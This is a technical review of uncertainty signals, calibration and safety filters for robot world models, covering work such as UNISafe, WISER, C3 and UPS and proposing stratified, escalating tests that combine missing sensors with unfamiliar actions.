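Suppose a robot loses its lidar, switches to a backup model trained without lidar, and then makes an unfamiliar movement. If the finding is right, the backup model's uncertainty about position would stay at its usual level, so a rule that stops the robot when uncertainty rises would not trigger.

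The usual level of uncertainty may be correct, however. Lidar readings were hard to predict, and the models without them had much lower errors on the remaining quantities, even under the adversarial policy. If the backup model still predicts the robot's position accurately, its uncertainty doesn't need to increase. The model would be dangerous only if its errors grew and its prediction intervals didn't widen, and Ghosh doesn't report coverage for these cases.

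If the lidar failed during operation, the original model would receive blank or frozen readings that it had never trained on, and its uncertainty could rise, fall or stay the same. Finding out which requires a test that combines a lost sensor with a new action.

### Warning signals in a video world model

Some world models generate video of what will happen after each action. These videos can look realistic but differ from what would really happen, which researchers call hallucination. The preprint by Hansen and Wang (2026), *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argues that this happens mainly where training data are scarce. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks.

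The model first compresses each image into a code. It then predicts the next code from the action, starting with random noise and refining it in several steps, and finally turns the code back into an image. Hansen and Wang distinguish three types of failure:

- In perceptual hallucination, the compression changes the scene before any prediction takes place. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the walls of a maze from the training data.
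- In action marginalization, the model largely ignores the action and generates a plausible video that would fit many actions.
- In scene divergence, a longer prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The first turns a predicted code into an image and back into a code, and measures how much the code changes. The second measures how much the prediction moves between the later refinement steps. The third repeats the prediction several times from different random noise and measures how much the results vary. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so they divide each one by the amount of motion.

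On 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video. Quality is how much closer the prediction was to the real video than repeating the last known frame would have been. The table gives the AUC for detecting two of the failures. A prediction counts as divergent if it is no better than repeating the last frame.

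| Signal | Ignored action | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Change after conversion to an image and back | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Movement between refinement steps | 86.8% | 93.9% |
| Variation between random starts | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| Amount of motion alone | 80.3% | 92.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 81.4% | 73.1% |
| Number of training frames for the task | 59.6% | 53.4% |

The signals rank failures well, but motion alone is almost as good at ranking scene divergence. This may be partly due to how the study defines divergence. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little is moving, so slow scenes are more likely to count as divergent. Dividing by motion also makes the signals larger in these scenes. For ignored actions, the three signals are 6 to 8 points better than motion alone, which is stronger evidence that they add information beyond motion.

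The third signal differs from ensemble disagreement because all the random starts use the same network, so their variation includes any randomness the network has learned to expect. A perfect model of a fair coin would predict heads from about half the random starts, even though it would have no epistemic uncertainty. A network that ignores the action would show the same variation for every action in a given scene, so the signal could indicate that the scene is difficult but not that a particular action is new.

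These rankings come from new recordings of familiar tasks. The ten remaining tasks give a partial check on unfamiliar tasks. Before the model trained on them, its predictions were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, and the first signal averaged 3.86. The developers then let the model choose actions for which this signal was high, collected 50 recordings per task, and trained the model on those recordings. Its predictions became 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame, and the signal fell to 1.14.

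But the signal didn't always fall when the errors did. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the part that predicts the next code, using random actions, predictions improved by 1.2 decibels but the signal rose from 3.77 to 4.17. The new tasks also look different from the old ones, so the results don't separate the effect of a new action from the effect of an unfamiliar scene.

Retraining the model on recordings of actions chosen with the signal also helped a planner that used it, raising the planner's average score on the new tasks from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on expert demonstrations instead raised the score to 0.362, but recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task. Still, 50 recordings can apparently be enough to help if they include the actions a planner is likely to need.

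### Ranking errors and stating their size

A signal can rank errors perfectly without being calibrated. Suppose a model predicts errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm for three movements, and the real errors are 10, 20 and 30 cm. The rank correlation is 1, but all three predictions are ten times too small. The ranking is enough to decide which movement a person should check first, but keeping a robot 5 cm away from an obstacle requires knowing the size of the error.

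Calibration data can supply the scale that an uncertainty signal lacks. If we divide each calibration error by its signal, split conformal prediction gives a multiplier that converts future signals into margins. But the multiplier comes from recorded actions and may not apply to new ones. Suppose the recorded actions are pushes and the multiplier is 10, so a signal of 1 gives a margin of 10 cm. A throw with the same signal might have an error of 50 cm. Even if the signal ranked throws correctly by error, their margins could all be too narrow.

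The preprint *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method that trains directly for calibration. C3 adds a network to a video model that predicts a robot's movements. For each small part of the compressed video, this network estimates the probability that the error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. One version uses a fixed threshold, another sorts errors into ranges, and a third accepts any threshold the user chooses.

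The network trains on a proper scoring rule, which is a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is an example. If a part of the video is accurate 70% of the time, stating a probability $p$ gives an average score of

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2.$$

This is 0.21 for $p$ = 70% and 0.25 for $p$ = 90%, so the network loses by overstating its confidence.

On held-out recordings from Bridge, a collection of real robot movements, Mei and colleagues report low ECE for all three versions. However, high confidence was a much weaker sign of low error than in the MMBench2 study. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the fixed threshold and −0.17 for the adjustable one. For the version with ranges, it was positive overall and −0.13 when they left out the ranges with large errors. Most parts of the videos had small errors, so a network could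 achieve a low ECE by giving high confidence nearly everywhere, without identifying the parts with larger errors.

Mei and colleagues then recorded 50 movements of a real robot in altered scenes, ten for each of five changes: unfamiliar background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and a gripper with a towel or soft toy attached. Their confidence maps show high uncertainty where the generated video goes wrong, such as near an unfamiliar background object as the robot approaches it. They describe the confidence as calibrated in these scenes too, but in the main text they support this with example images and report no ECE for the altered scenes. The evidence that the model can detect its errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that its confidence is calibrated.

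None of the five changes introduced a new kind of movement. Mei and colleagues chose light gripper attachments so that the robot would move almost as before. The confidence network learns from errors on recorded movements, so, like the video model, it has no training data on new kinds of movement. Two confidence networks could agree on every recorded push, yet one might give a throw 90% confidence and the other 20%. Mei and colleagues therefore limit their theoretical guarantee to the training distribution.

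## Robots that reject a sensor, reject an action or ask for help

A warning signal can rank predictions by reliability, but a robot also needs a threshold at which to change its behaviour. The three systems in this section respond to uncertainty by replacing a risky action, ignoring a sensor or asking a person for help. For each one, we need to know what data its developers used to set the threshold, because any guarantee applies only to cases like the ones in that data.

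### Steering away from uncertain predictions

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one if it looks dangerous. In 2025, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, presented UNISafe, a filter that learns from the predictions of a world model. It gives each state $z$ the value

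$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$, and $\ell(z)$ is a safety margin that is negative when the robot has failed. $V$ is the worst margin the robot will meet if it always takes the best available action. A car one metre from a wall has a positive $\ell$, but if it is going too fast to brake, its $V$ is negative. The filter replaces an action when the value of the predicted next state is too low.

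This fails if the world model predicts the next state wrongly. In one example, a simulated car drives into a dangerous area missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that it suddenly reappears somewhere safe. UNISafe therefore replaces the margin with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

where $u$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, $\varepsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A prediction with uncertainty above $\varepsilon$ has a negative margin, just like a crash. Because $V$ looks ahead, the robot also avoids actions that would lead to uncertain states several steps later.

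To measure $u$, an ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next state. Each network outputs a bell curve, whose width represents the randomness it expects in the outcome. The uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged curves minus the average entropy of the separate curves, so it is zero when all the networks predict the same curve, however wide. For two networks whose curves have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the formula reduces to

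$$u = \log 2 - \log\bigl(1 + e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}\bigr).$$

Suppose two networks predict stopping points for a cup that are 4 cm apart. The uncertainty $u$ is 0.67 if both predictions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, but only 0.12 if both standard deviations are 4 cm. It cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of networks, which is 1.6 for five and 2.3 for ten. Once the predicted distributions no longer overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes $u$. So $u$ can help a robot decide whether to reject an action, but it doesn't estimate how large the error will be.

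### A limit on false alarms

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. They calibrated on whole recordings because successive steps within a recording aren't exchangeable. For each of 100 recordings of a simulated task with blocks, they found the level of uncertainty that 95% of the steps stayed below. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 levels as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of the steps stay below the threshold.

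This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar movements but not how many dangerous, unfamiliar movements the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no such movements. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this and report that requiring every step of a recording to stay below the threshold made it too high in practice, so the filter missed unfamiliar movements. Allowing 5% of the steps to exceed the threshold lowered it, but the conformal guarantee doesn't establish whether 5% is the right choice.

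The false-alarm limit is also less certain with little data. For a physical robot playing Jenga, the threshold came from 30 recordings, with both levels set to 90% instead of 95%. With calibration sets of this size, the share of familiar recordings that meet the limit varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

### Results in simulation and with a real tower

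The effect of the threshold is easiest to see in a simulation of a car that must stay out of two strips of a map. The training data contained 1,000 safe drives and none that entered the strips. Seo and colleagues computed the right answer for every state and compared it with the filter's answer.

| Threshold | Safe states classified as safe | Unsafe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
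| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

The calibrated threshold worked well here, but the guarantee didn't ensure that it would. If the uncertainty estimates for the unsafe states had been slightly lower, the same procedure could have produced a result like the one in the last row.

In another driving task, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map. The training data included 50 random drives, some of which hit it. The filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe without the uncertainty term and 5% with it. The term also raised the share of safe drives from 181 difficult starting positions from 63% to 82%. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters were equally accurate, so the uncertainty term helped mainly when the data contained few failures. The researchers also had to switch the term off when the car left the map, where the car was safe but the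 model's uncertainty was high. They used the car's true position to do this, which may not be available to a robot in an unfamiliar place.

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. The method in the last row measures uncertainty by the spread of the networks' average predictions, without separating out expected randomness.

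| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, spread of predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than a filter designed only for known failures, but it replaced five times as many actions. When a different policy controlled the arm, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%.

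In the physical test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can stop dangerous actions on a real robot. However, all the replayed sequences had caused collapses, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good player. The arrangement of the blocks also stayed nearly the same, and the world model had trained on 90 other or similar collapses.

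### When nobody reports the lost sensor

UNISafe assumes that no unexpected disturbance affects the camera while the robot is working. Calibration by mask has a similar weakness, because it can't correct for a faulty camera that the mask still marks as present.

Suppose the intervals cover 95% of cases when the system uses the right margin for a lost camera, and 76% when it uses the margin for complete inputs. If the system detects 80% of camera failures, and detection is unrelated to the size of the error, coverage among cases with a failed camera is

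$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 76\% = 91.2\%.$$

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, try to identify the faulty sensor from the world model itself. Their method, WISER, appeared in the 2026 Findings of CVPR, a computer vision conference. It uses the model's "surprise", which is how far the new sensor readings move its estimate of the current state from what it had predicted:

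$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid h, x)\ \|\ p(z \mid h)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the model's record of the past, $x$ is the new readings, $p$ is the prediction before the readings and $q$ is the estimate after them. At each moment, WISER does the following:

1. It measures the surprise from each sensor alone.
2. It starts again with all the sensors and removes them one by one, the most surprising first, measuring the surprise after each removal.
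3. It chooses the robot's action using the combination with the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, this takes 14 measurements instead of one for each of the 127 possible combinations. Training randomly hides sensors from the world model, so that a missing sensor doesn't itself cause much surprise.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested WISER in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in Safety Gymnasium, where simple simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without hitting obstacles. They added noise, glare, delays and other faults to some sensors, and gave the robot no signal that they had done so. In CARLA, they compared methods in 72 settings across three driving tasks, with up to five faulty sensors. They report that WISER's scores fell only mildly as more sensors failed, while the ordinary world model's scores often dropped to near zero or below. Under random pixel noise, WISER also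 did about as well as a model trained on that noise. In Safety Gymnasium, it had the highest scores under the simulated faults, and its ratio of score to safety violations was competitive with those of the other methods. The paper presents these results as charts without exact scores.

The tests favoured this approach because at least one sensor always worked and the sensors shared much of their information. Four of the seven inputs in CARLA were bird's-eye maps drawn by the simulator, and Safety Gymnasium provided three overlapping camera views. A car that loses its only lidar may have no other sensor that provides similar information.

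Low surprise also doesn't mean a sensor is right. A sensor that provides no information leaves the prediction unchanged, so its surprise is zero. If a child runs into the road, a working camera may cause high surprise while a frozen one shows the empty road that the model expected. WISER would then tend to keep the frozen camera and ignore the working one. A developer can reduce this risk by listing sensors that WISER must always keep. In CARLA, delayed images lowered every method's scores, perhaps partly because an old image still looks plausible.

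WISER chooses an action and doesn't produce an interval, so the experiments don't measure coverage. To combine it with calibration by mask, a developer could add simulated faults to the calibration cases, let WISER choose the sensors and treat its choice as the mask. The calibration cases would then go through the same selection as new cases, which is also the rule for systems that request inputs. The guarantee would apply only if real faults resembled the simulated ones.

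### Rejecting the only camera

For a robot with a single camera, which can't switch to another sensor, WISER compares each image with the world model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its average in normal driving, WISER tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the image still fails, the robot ignores it and relies on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives, though these predictions gradually drift from reality.

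The false-alarm rate of a threshold set at five standard deviations depends on the distribution of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one normal image in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold. Without any assumption about the distribution, we can only say that at most one in 26 would. As with UNISafe, we can't tell from the threshold how many faulty images get through.

In a further experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced this check with either an image classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognize random pixel noise or the surprise measure. The table gives average scores on a four-lane driving task in CARLA with 75% of the images corrupted.

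| Fault | Classifier trained on pixel noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness and contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier was much better on the fault it had trained on and much worse on three of the other four. The scores varied widely, by ±131 to ±634, but the pattern is still a clear example of a detector working on familiar faults and failing on new ones. A developer who had tested only with pixel noise would have chosen the wrong detector.

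### Acting, asking a question or requesting a correction

A robot may be uncertain because it doesn't know what the user wants or because it can't do the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system called UPS that responds differently to each case. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and a world model predicts a video of each outcome. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and a second vision-language model estimates the probability that each description matches the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

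Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of plausible options, which determines what the robot does:

- If the set contains one outcome, the robot carries out that sequence.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control. These corrections later train a small network that adjusts the policy.

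The vision-language model can be overconfident when an instruction is vague. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed sequences use the right-hand hole. If we ask the model directly, it may give the right-hand hole nearly all the probability. UPS first prompts the model to consider what the user might have meant. If it estimates a 75% chance that the user is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets 75% and "none of the above" gets 25%. Both are above the 20% cut-off, so both are in the set and the robot asks the user. If the user answers that they are left-handed, only "none of the above" remains and the robot requests a correction.

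The calibration data for each task were 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous. Each task takes two or three decisions, so the method finds the lowest probability that the model gave to any right option at any decision, and scores the whole task as one minus that probability. With a target of 85%, the cut-off is one minus the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. In a new task of the same kind, the sets have at least an 85% chance of containing every right option at every decision.

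Yuan and colleagues say this ensures that the robot succeeds or chooses the right kind of help in 85% of cases, assuming the predicted videos and their descriptions are correct. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiments don't test new wording.

The table shows results for a real robot that had to place a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. "Uncalibrated" is an earlier method that uses the vision-language model's choice directly.

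| Instructions | Method | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Acted and failed | Asked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Uncalibrated | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Clear | UPS | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Clear | UPS after corrections | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | Uncalibrated | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Ambiguous | UPS | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | UPS after corrections | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

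Asking questions greatly reduced failures on ambiguous instructions. Training on the corrections then raised the success rate, but failed actions also rose, from three to six in 40 trials, because the robot had stopped asking for help in cases where it still sometimes failed. The increase could be chance with so few trials, but it shows why we should report failed actions as well as successes. On a harder task with a real robot and a simulated one, the final success rate was below 85%, which the researchers attribute to their world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact.

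They measured human effort as the share of steps in which a person intervened.

| Who decides when a person intervenes | Cup | Inserting a block | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| A person watching the robot | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disagreement between policy networks | 16% | 26% | 27% |

Disagreement between policies is a poor reason to call for help when there are several good ways to do a task. However, the comparison favours UPS because it counts each question as a single step, and a person probably takes longer to read and answer a question than to do one step of remote control. UPS is also only one percentage point better than a person watching when the task is inserting a block, although that person has to watch all the time.

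### Familiar thresholds and unfamiliar cases

UNISafe sets its threshold from recordings like its training data, WISER from normal driving, and UPS from a fixed list of instructions. None of this data shows how the systems will respond to a new kind of problem.

Suppose a filter stops any movement that scores above 0.5, and 95% of familiar movements score below that. When the robot throws an object, the networks disagree and the score is 0.9, so the filter stops every throw. When it pushes an unusually slippery cup, the networks all make the same wrong prediction and the score is 0.1, so the filter allows every push. The guarantee that 95% of familiar movements pass holds in both cases, but it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar movements the filter stops.

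UNISafe has an easier task than the disagreement measure that Vakalis tested on random actions, because it doesn't need to rank unfamiliar actions by error as long as they all score above the threshold. That still depends on the networks disagreeing about those actions. With UPS, if the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will land in the bin, the description will match the instruction and the robot may act with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding the world model's uncertainty in future work.

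UNISafe also makes the robot halt and ask for help if even the replacement action's uncertainty is above the threshold. In demonstrations, the Jenga robot continued when the target block had a different colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. But this rule uses the same networks and threshold as the filter, so it will usually miss the dangers that the filter misses. Seo and colleagues show examples of halts but don't report how often the rule is right.

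### The cost of stopping too often

A developer can catch more unfamiliar cases by lowering the threshold, but the robot will then interrupt more familiar ones. In the block task, using the spread of predictions instead of UNISafe's usual measure prevented 20 more failures per 1,000 attempts but left 200 more attempts unfinished. If a failure costs $c$ times as much as an unfinished attempt, the more cautious version is better only when

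$$20c > 200, \quad \text{so} \quad c > 10.$$

This might be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone, but not if the robot only drops a wooden block.

When real problems are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are unfamiliar, and a system raises an alarm on all of them and on 5% of the familiar ones. It raises about 60 alarms, of which about 50 are false. A person who finds nothing wrong five times out of six may start to ignore the alarms.

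False alarms within a task can also add up. Up to 10% of the steps in a familiar recording can exceed the Jenga threshold. If the filter checks all 15 camera images each second, it could replace an action more than once a second during normal play. These replacements matter less if the robot can still finish the task, so the number of unfinished attempts is more informative than the number of replaced actions.

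Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm can usually stop beside a Jenga tower without harm, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a collision. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car with an unreliable camera could pull over instead. It would have to find the side of the road using its remaining sensors, or using predictions that become less accurate the longer it drives without a usable image.

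## Testing by strata and by escalation blocks

A system that works well on familiar cases may fail when it loses a sensor, when a planner chooses an unfamiliar action, or when both happen. To find out, evaluators can test each combination of sensors and actions separately, then make the conditions gradually harder. Several recent studies do part of this, but none of those described below tests missing inputs together with new actions.

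### A crossed test

The test has five steps.

1. List the masks and the classes of action in advance. For a robot, the masks might be "all sensors" and "no camera", and the action classes might be ranges of pushing speed.
2. Cross the two lists to make a grid. Each cell is a stratum, such as "no camera, fast push".
3. Freeze the model, the calibrated margins and the threshold for hand-over.
4. Collect test cases for every cell that played no part in training or calibration.
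5. For each cell, report the number of cases, the coverage (or ECE for a classifier), the average interval width, the hand-over rate and the error rate among accepted cases.

A poor system can do well on any one of these figures. Very wide intervals have high coverage, and a system that accepts only a few easy cases has a low error rate. We should measure coverage on all cases, including those the system hands over, so that we can judge the intervals separately from the decision to use them.

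ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is 80% confident in each of 100 cases, and we divide them at random into ten bins of ten. Chance alone makes the accuracy in a typical bin differ from 80% by about ten percentage points, so the ECE is about 10%. With 500 cases it would be about 4.5%. A small cell can therefore look worse calibrated than a large one even when there is no real difference.

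*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and a measure of ranking alongside the calibration gap. Otherwise an uninformative forecast, such as one based only on how far a task has progressed, can look good.

### Why passing two separate tests isn't enough

Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a table. For every cm/s of speed, a box slides 0.20 cm on a dry table and 0.25 cm on a wet one. The robot needs its camera to detect whether the table is wet. Its prediction intervals have a fixed margin of 1 cm.

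With the camera, the robot predicts both slow and fast pushes accurately. Without it, the best it can do is assume 0.225 cm per cm/s of push speed. The error is then 0.5 cm for a push at 20 cm/s, well within the margin, but 1.5 cm for a push at 60 cm/s. The robot therefore passes a test of slow pushes without the camera and a test of fast pushes with it, but every interval misses if the camera fails during fast pushes.

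Separate calibration for each mask wouldn't solve this problem if all the calibration pushes were slow. The margin without the camera would be based on errors of 0.5 cm, so it would be even narrower than before.

Whether a new action triggers a warning can also depend on which sensors are missing. Ghosh's lidar results suggest that a robot without lidar might get no warning.

Testing one change at a time leaves many combinations untested. Three masks and four levels of action make 12 combinations. This method covers the four levels with all sensors present and the three masks with familiar actions. These groups share one combination, so it covers only 6 of the 12.

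### Raising the severity in blocks

A developer can find out how much change a system can tolerate by testing it under conditions ordered from mild to severe. An escalation block is a group of test cases at one level of severity. Ovadia and colleagues did something similar for images, applying each distortion at five intensities.

In the phrase "escalation block", "escalation" refers only to the rising severity of the test. The phrase has no established definition, and it could confuse readers because "escalation" often means hand-over. For example, *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents on synthetic patient histories and classifies their first escalation as early, late or within an acceptable window.

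For masks, the number of lost sensors is a simple measure of severity. For actions, the developer needs a measure of distance from the training data. For a push, this could be how much its speed exceeds that of the fastest recorded push. If a movement is described by several numbers, the developer can divide each number by its standard deviation in the training data and measure the distance to the nearest training movement from a similar state. Held-out recordings then show what distance is normal. If 95% of them are within a distance of 1 from a training example, an action at a distance of 4 is clearly unusual.

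These two scales don't combine into a single order of severity. We can't say in general whether losing two sensors during a familiar push is more severe than losing one during an unfamiliar push. It's better to run a separate series of increasingly unfamiliar actions for each mask, and a separate series with more and more sensors missing for each action level.

In each series, the developer looks for the first block where calibration fails and checks whether the hand-over rate rises before that block. An early rise gives people some warning and means the system accepts fewer cases, while a flat rate gives no warning of the failure. The error rate among accepted cases shows whether the system hands over the right ones.

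### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A robot has a camera, lidar and touch sensors, and its prediction intervals are nominally 90%. Its training data contain pushes up to a certain speed. The developer tests three masks and four speed ranges, with 500 pushes in each cell. The table gives coverage, with the hand-over rate in brackets.

| Sensors working | Recorded speeds | Up to 25% faster | 25–50% faster | 50–100% faster |
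|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94% (4%) | 94% (6%) | 93% (10%) | 92% (18%) |
| Lidar and touch | 94% (6%) | 93% (9%) | 92% (15%) | 90% (25%) |
| Touch only | 93% (9%) | 92% (10%) | 88% (10%) | 65% (11%) |

Average coverage over all 6,000 pushes is exactly 90%, but the intervals miss 35% of the fastest pushes when only the touch sensors work. As in the first section's example of a lost sensor, slightly higher coverage on the other pushes hides the failure. If this combination made up 1% of pushes in real use, it would lower average coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points.

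Testing one change at a time would also miss the problem, because coverage is at least 92% in every cell of the first row and first column. Averages by mask and by speed range would raise some suspicion but understate the failure. Average coverage is 84.5% for all touch-only pushes and 82.3% for all pushes in the fastest range.

The next table follows the series with touch sensors only.

| Speed | Average interval width | Hand-over rate | Misses among all pushes | Misses among accepted pushes |
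|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speeds | 6.0 cm | 9% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Up to 25% faster | 6.1 cm | 10% | 8% | 6.7% |
| 25–50% faster | 6.3 cm | 10% | 12% | 11.1% |
| 50–100% faster | 6.4 cm | 11% | 35% | 34.8% |

Calibration clearly fails in the last block, with almost no warning. The intervals hardly widen, and the system hands over only 11% of pushes, about the same as in the earlier blocks. When lidar is available, the hand-over rate rises steadily with speed, so the warning in this example seems to depend on lidar.

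The developer could make the robot hand over every push above the recorded speeds when only touch sensors work. If the developer instead adjusts the margins or the threshold after seeing these results, the new version needs fresh test data.

### How many cases each cell needs

If the true coverage in a cell is 90% and the $n$ test cases are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is

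$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}.$$

If true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points for 100 cases and 1.3 for 500. The 88% in the invented grid is therefore compatible with a true coverage of 90%.

This formula describes one frozen system. True coverage also varies between calibration sets, so if a new calibration set and a new test set each have about 500 cases, the combined standard deviation is about 1.9 points. This matters for judging the calibration method in general, but a developer about to use one particular system needs to know only that system's coverage.

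Testing many cells creates another problem. Suppose coverage is really 90% in all 12 cells, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%.$$

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the 5% by the number of cells, so each cell has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.42%. A cell with 500 cases then fails if its measured coverage is about 86% or lower, and a cell with 100 cases fails at 80% or lower. The last cell in the invented grid would fail easily with either number of cases.

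Smaller failures are harder to detect. If true coverage in a cell is 85%, the corrected test detects the failure more than three-quarters of the time with 500 cases, but only about one time in ten with 100. A small test can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

With hundreds of cells, a developer may prefer to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. Each cell's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the one observed if its true coverage were 90%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $0.05k/m$, and flags the $k$ cells with the smallest p-values. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) used this procedure for 24 planned comparisons. Two of them never ran, but the study kept $m$ at 24 so that their absence didn't loosen the thresholds for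 the other 22.

These rules treat a cell as sound until the data show otherwise. For a dangerous machine, it may be better to require evidence that each cell is sound. Suppose the developer approves a cell only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that coverage is above 85%. A cell with 500 cases can then have at most 61 misses, and a cell with 100 cases can have at most 8. The developer doesn't need to correct for testing several cells if the system is approved only when every cell passes, because a system with any cell at or below 85% coverage has at most a 5% chance of approval.

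But good systems often fail this stricter test. A system with 90% coverage in all 12 cells would pass a little over half the time with 500 cases per cell, and almost never with 100.

Escalation blocks make partial approval possible. The developer fixes the order of the blocks, applies the strict test to each one in turn and stops at the first that doesn't pass. A bad block can be approved only if the first bad block in the series passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The developer can therefore approve the robot up to a certain speed without correcting for the number of blocks. With several series, the developer has to divide the 5% between them.

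### Cases that aren't independent

Successive steps in one recording tend to have similar errors, so 500 steps contain less information than 500 separate pushes. If each recording has $m$ steps and the correlation between errors in the same recording is $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 25 recordings of 20 steps each and a correlation of 0.2 between steps in the same recording, the 500 steps provide as much information as about 104 independent cases. The standard error is then 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if all 500 steps were independent.

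One solution is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole recordings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends this for agents that take many steps, along with refitting any calibration in each resample. Nandakishore's evaluation had five decisions from each of 200 cases. Resampling whole cases gave a confidence interval for accuracy 1.19 times as wide as the interval that treated the decisions as independent. The 1,000 decisions therefore gave about as much information about accuracy as 710 independent ones.

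### Graded loss of sensors

Some benchmarks already raise the severity of sensor loss in steps. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six model designs on nine datasets, including heart and sleep recordings and intensive-care records. It removed each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, or blanked out 20% or 50% of the time steps within each channel.

The best design depended on the type of failure. The table shows the AUC of three of the six designs for predicting death in hospital from intensive-care records.

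| Design | Complete data | Half the channels removed | Half the time steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseMoE | 80.6% | 61.6% | 79.3% |
| Maestro | 81.2% | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| Flex-MoE | 76.7% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

FuseMoE was the best of the six when time steps were missing and almost the worst when channels were missing. A single test of "missing data" would hide this difference.

Training on missing inputs may also protect a model only up to the severity used in training. On data from wearable sensors, Maestro's training removed at most about 40% of the modalities. Its AUC was 95.6% with complete data and 93.1% when each channel was removed with a probability of 20%. At 50%, it dropped to 86.4%, the lowest of the six models. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to the limit in training. This is plausible, but the models' designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate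 the cause.

MuteBench scores models on AUC and F1, which measure classification performance rather than calibration. Most of the models were also trained on data with the same type and rate of missing inputs as the test data, so the benchmark shows how well a model can do when its developers expect those conditions. A test of unexpected failures would freeze one model and then increase the severity of the failures.

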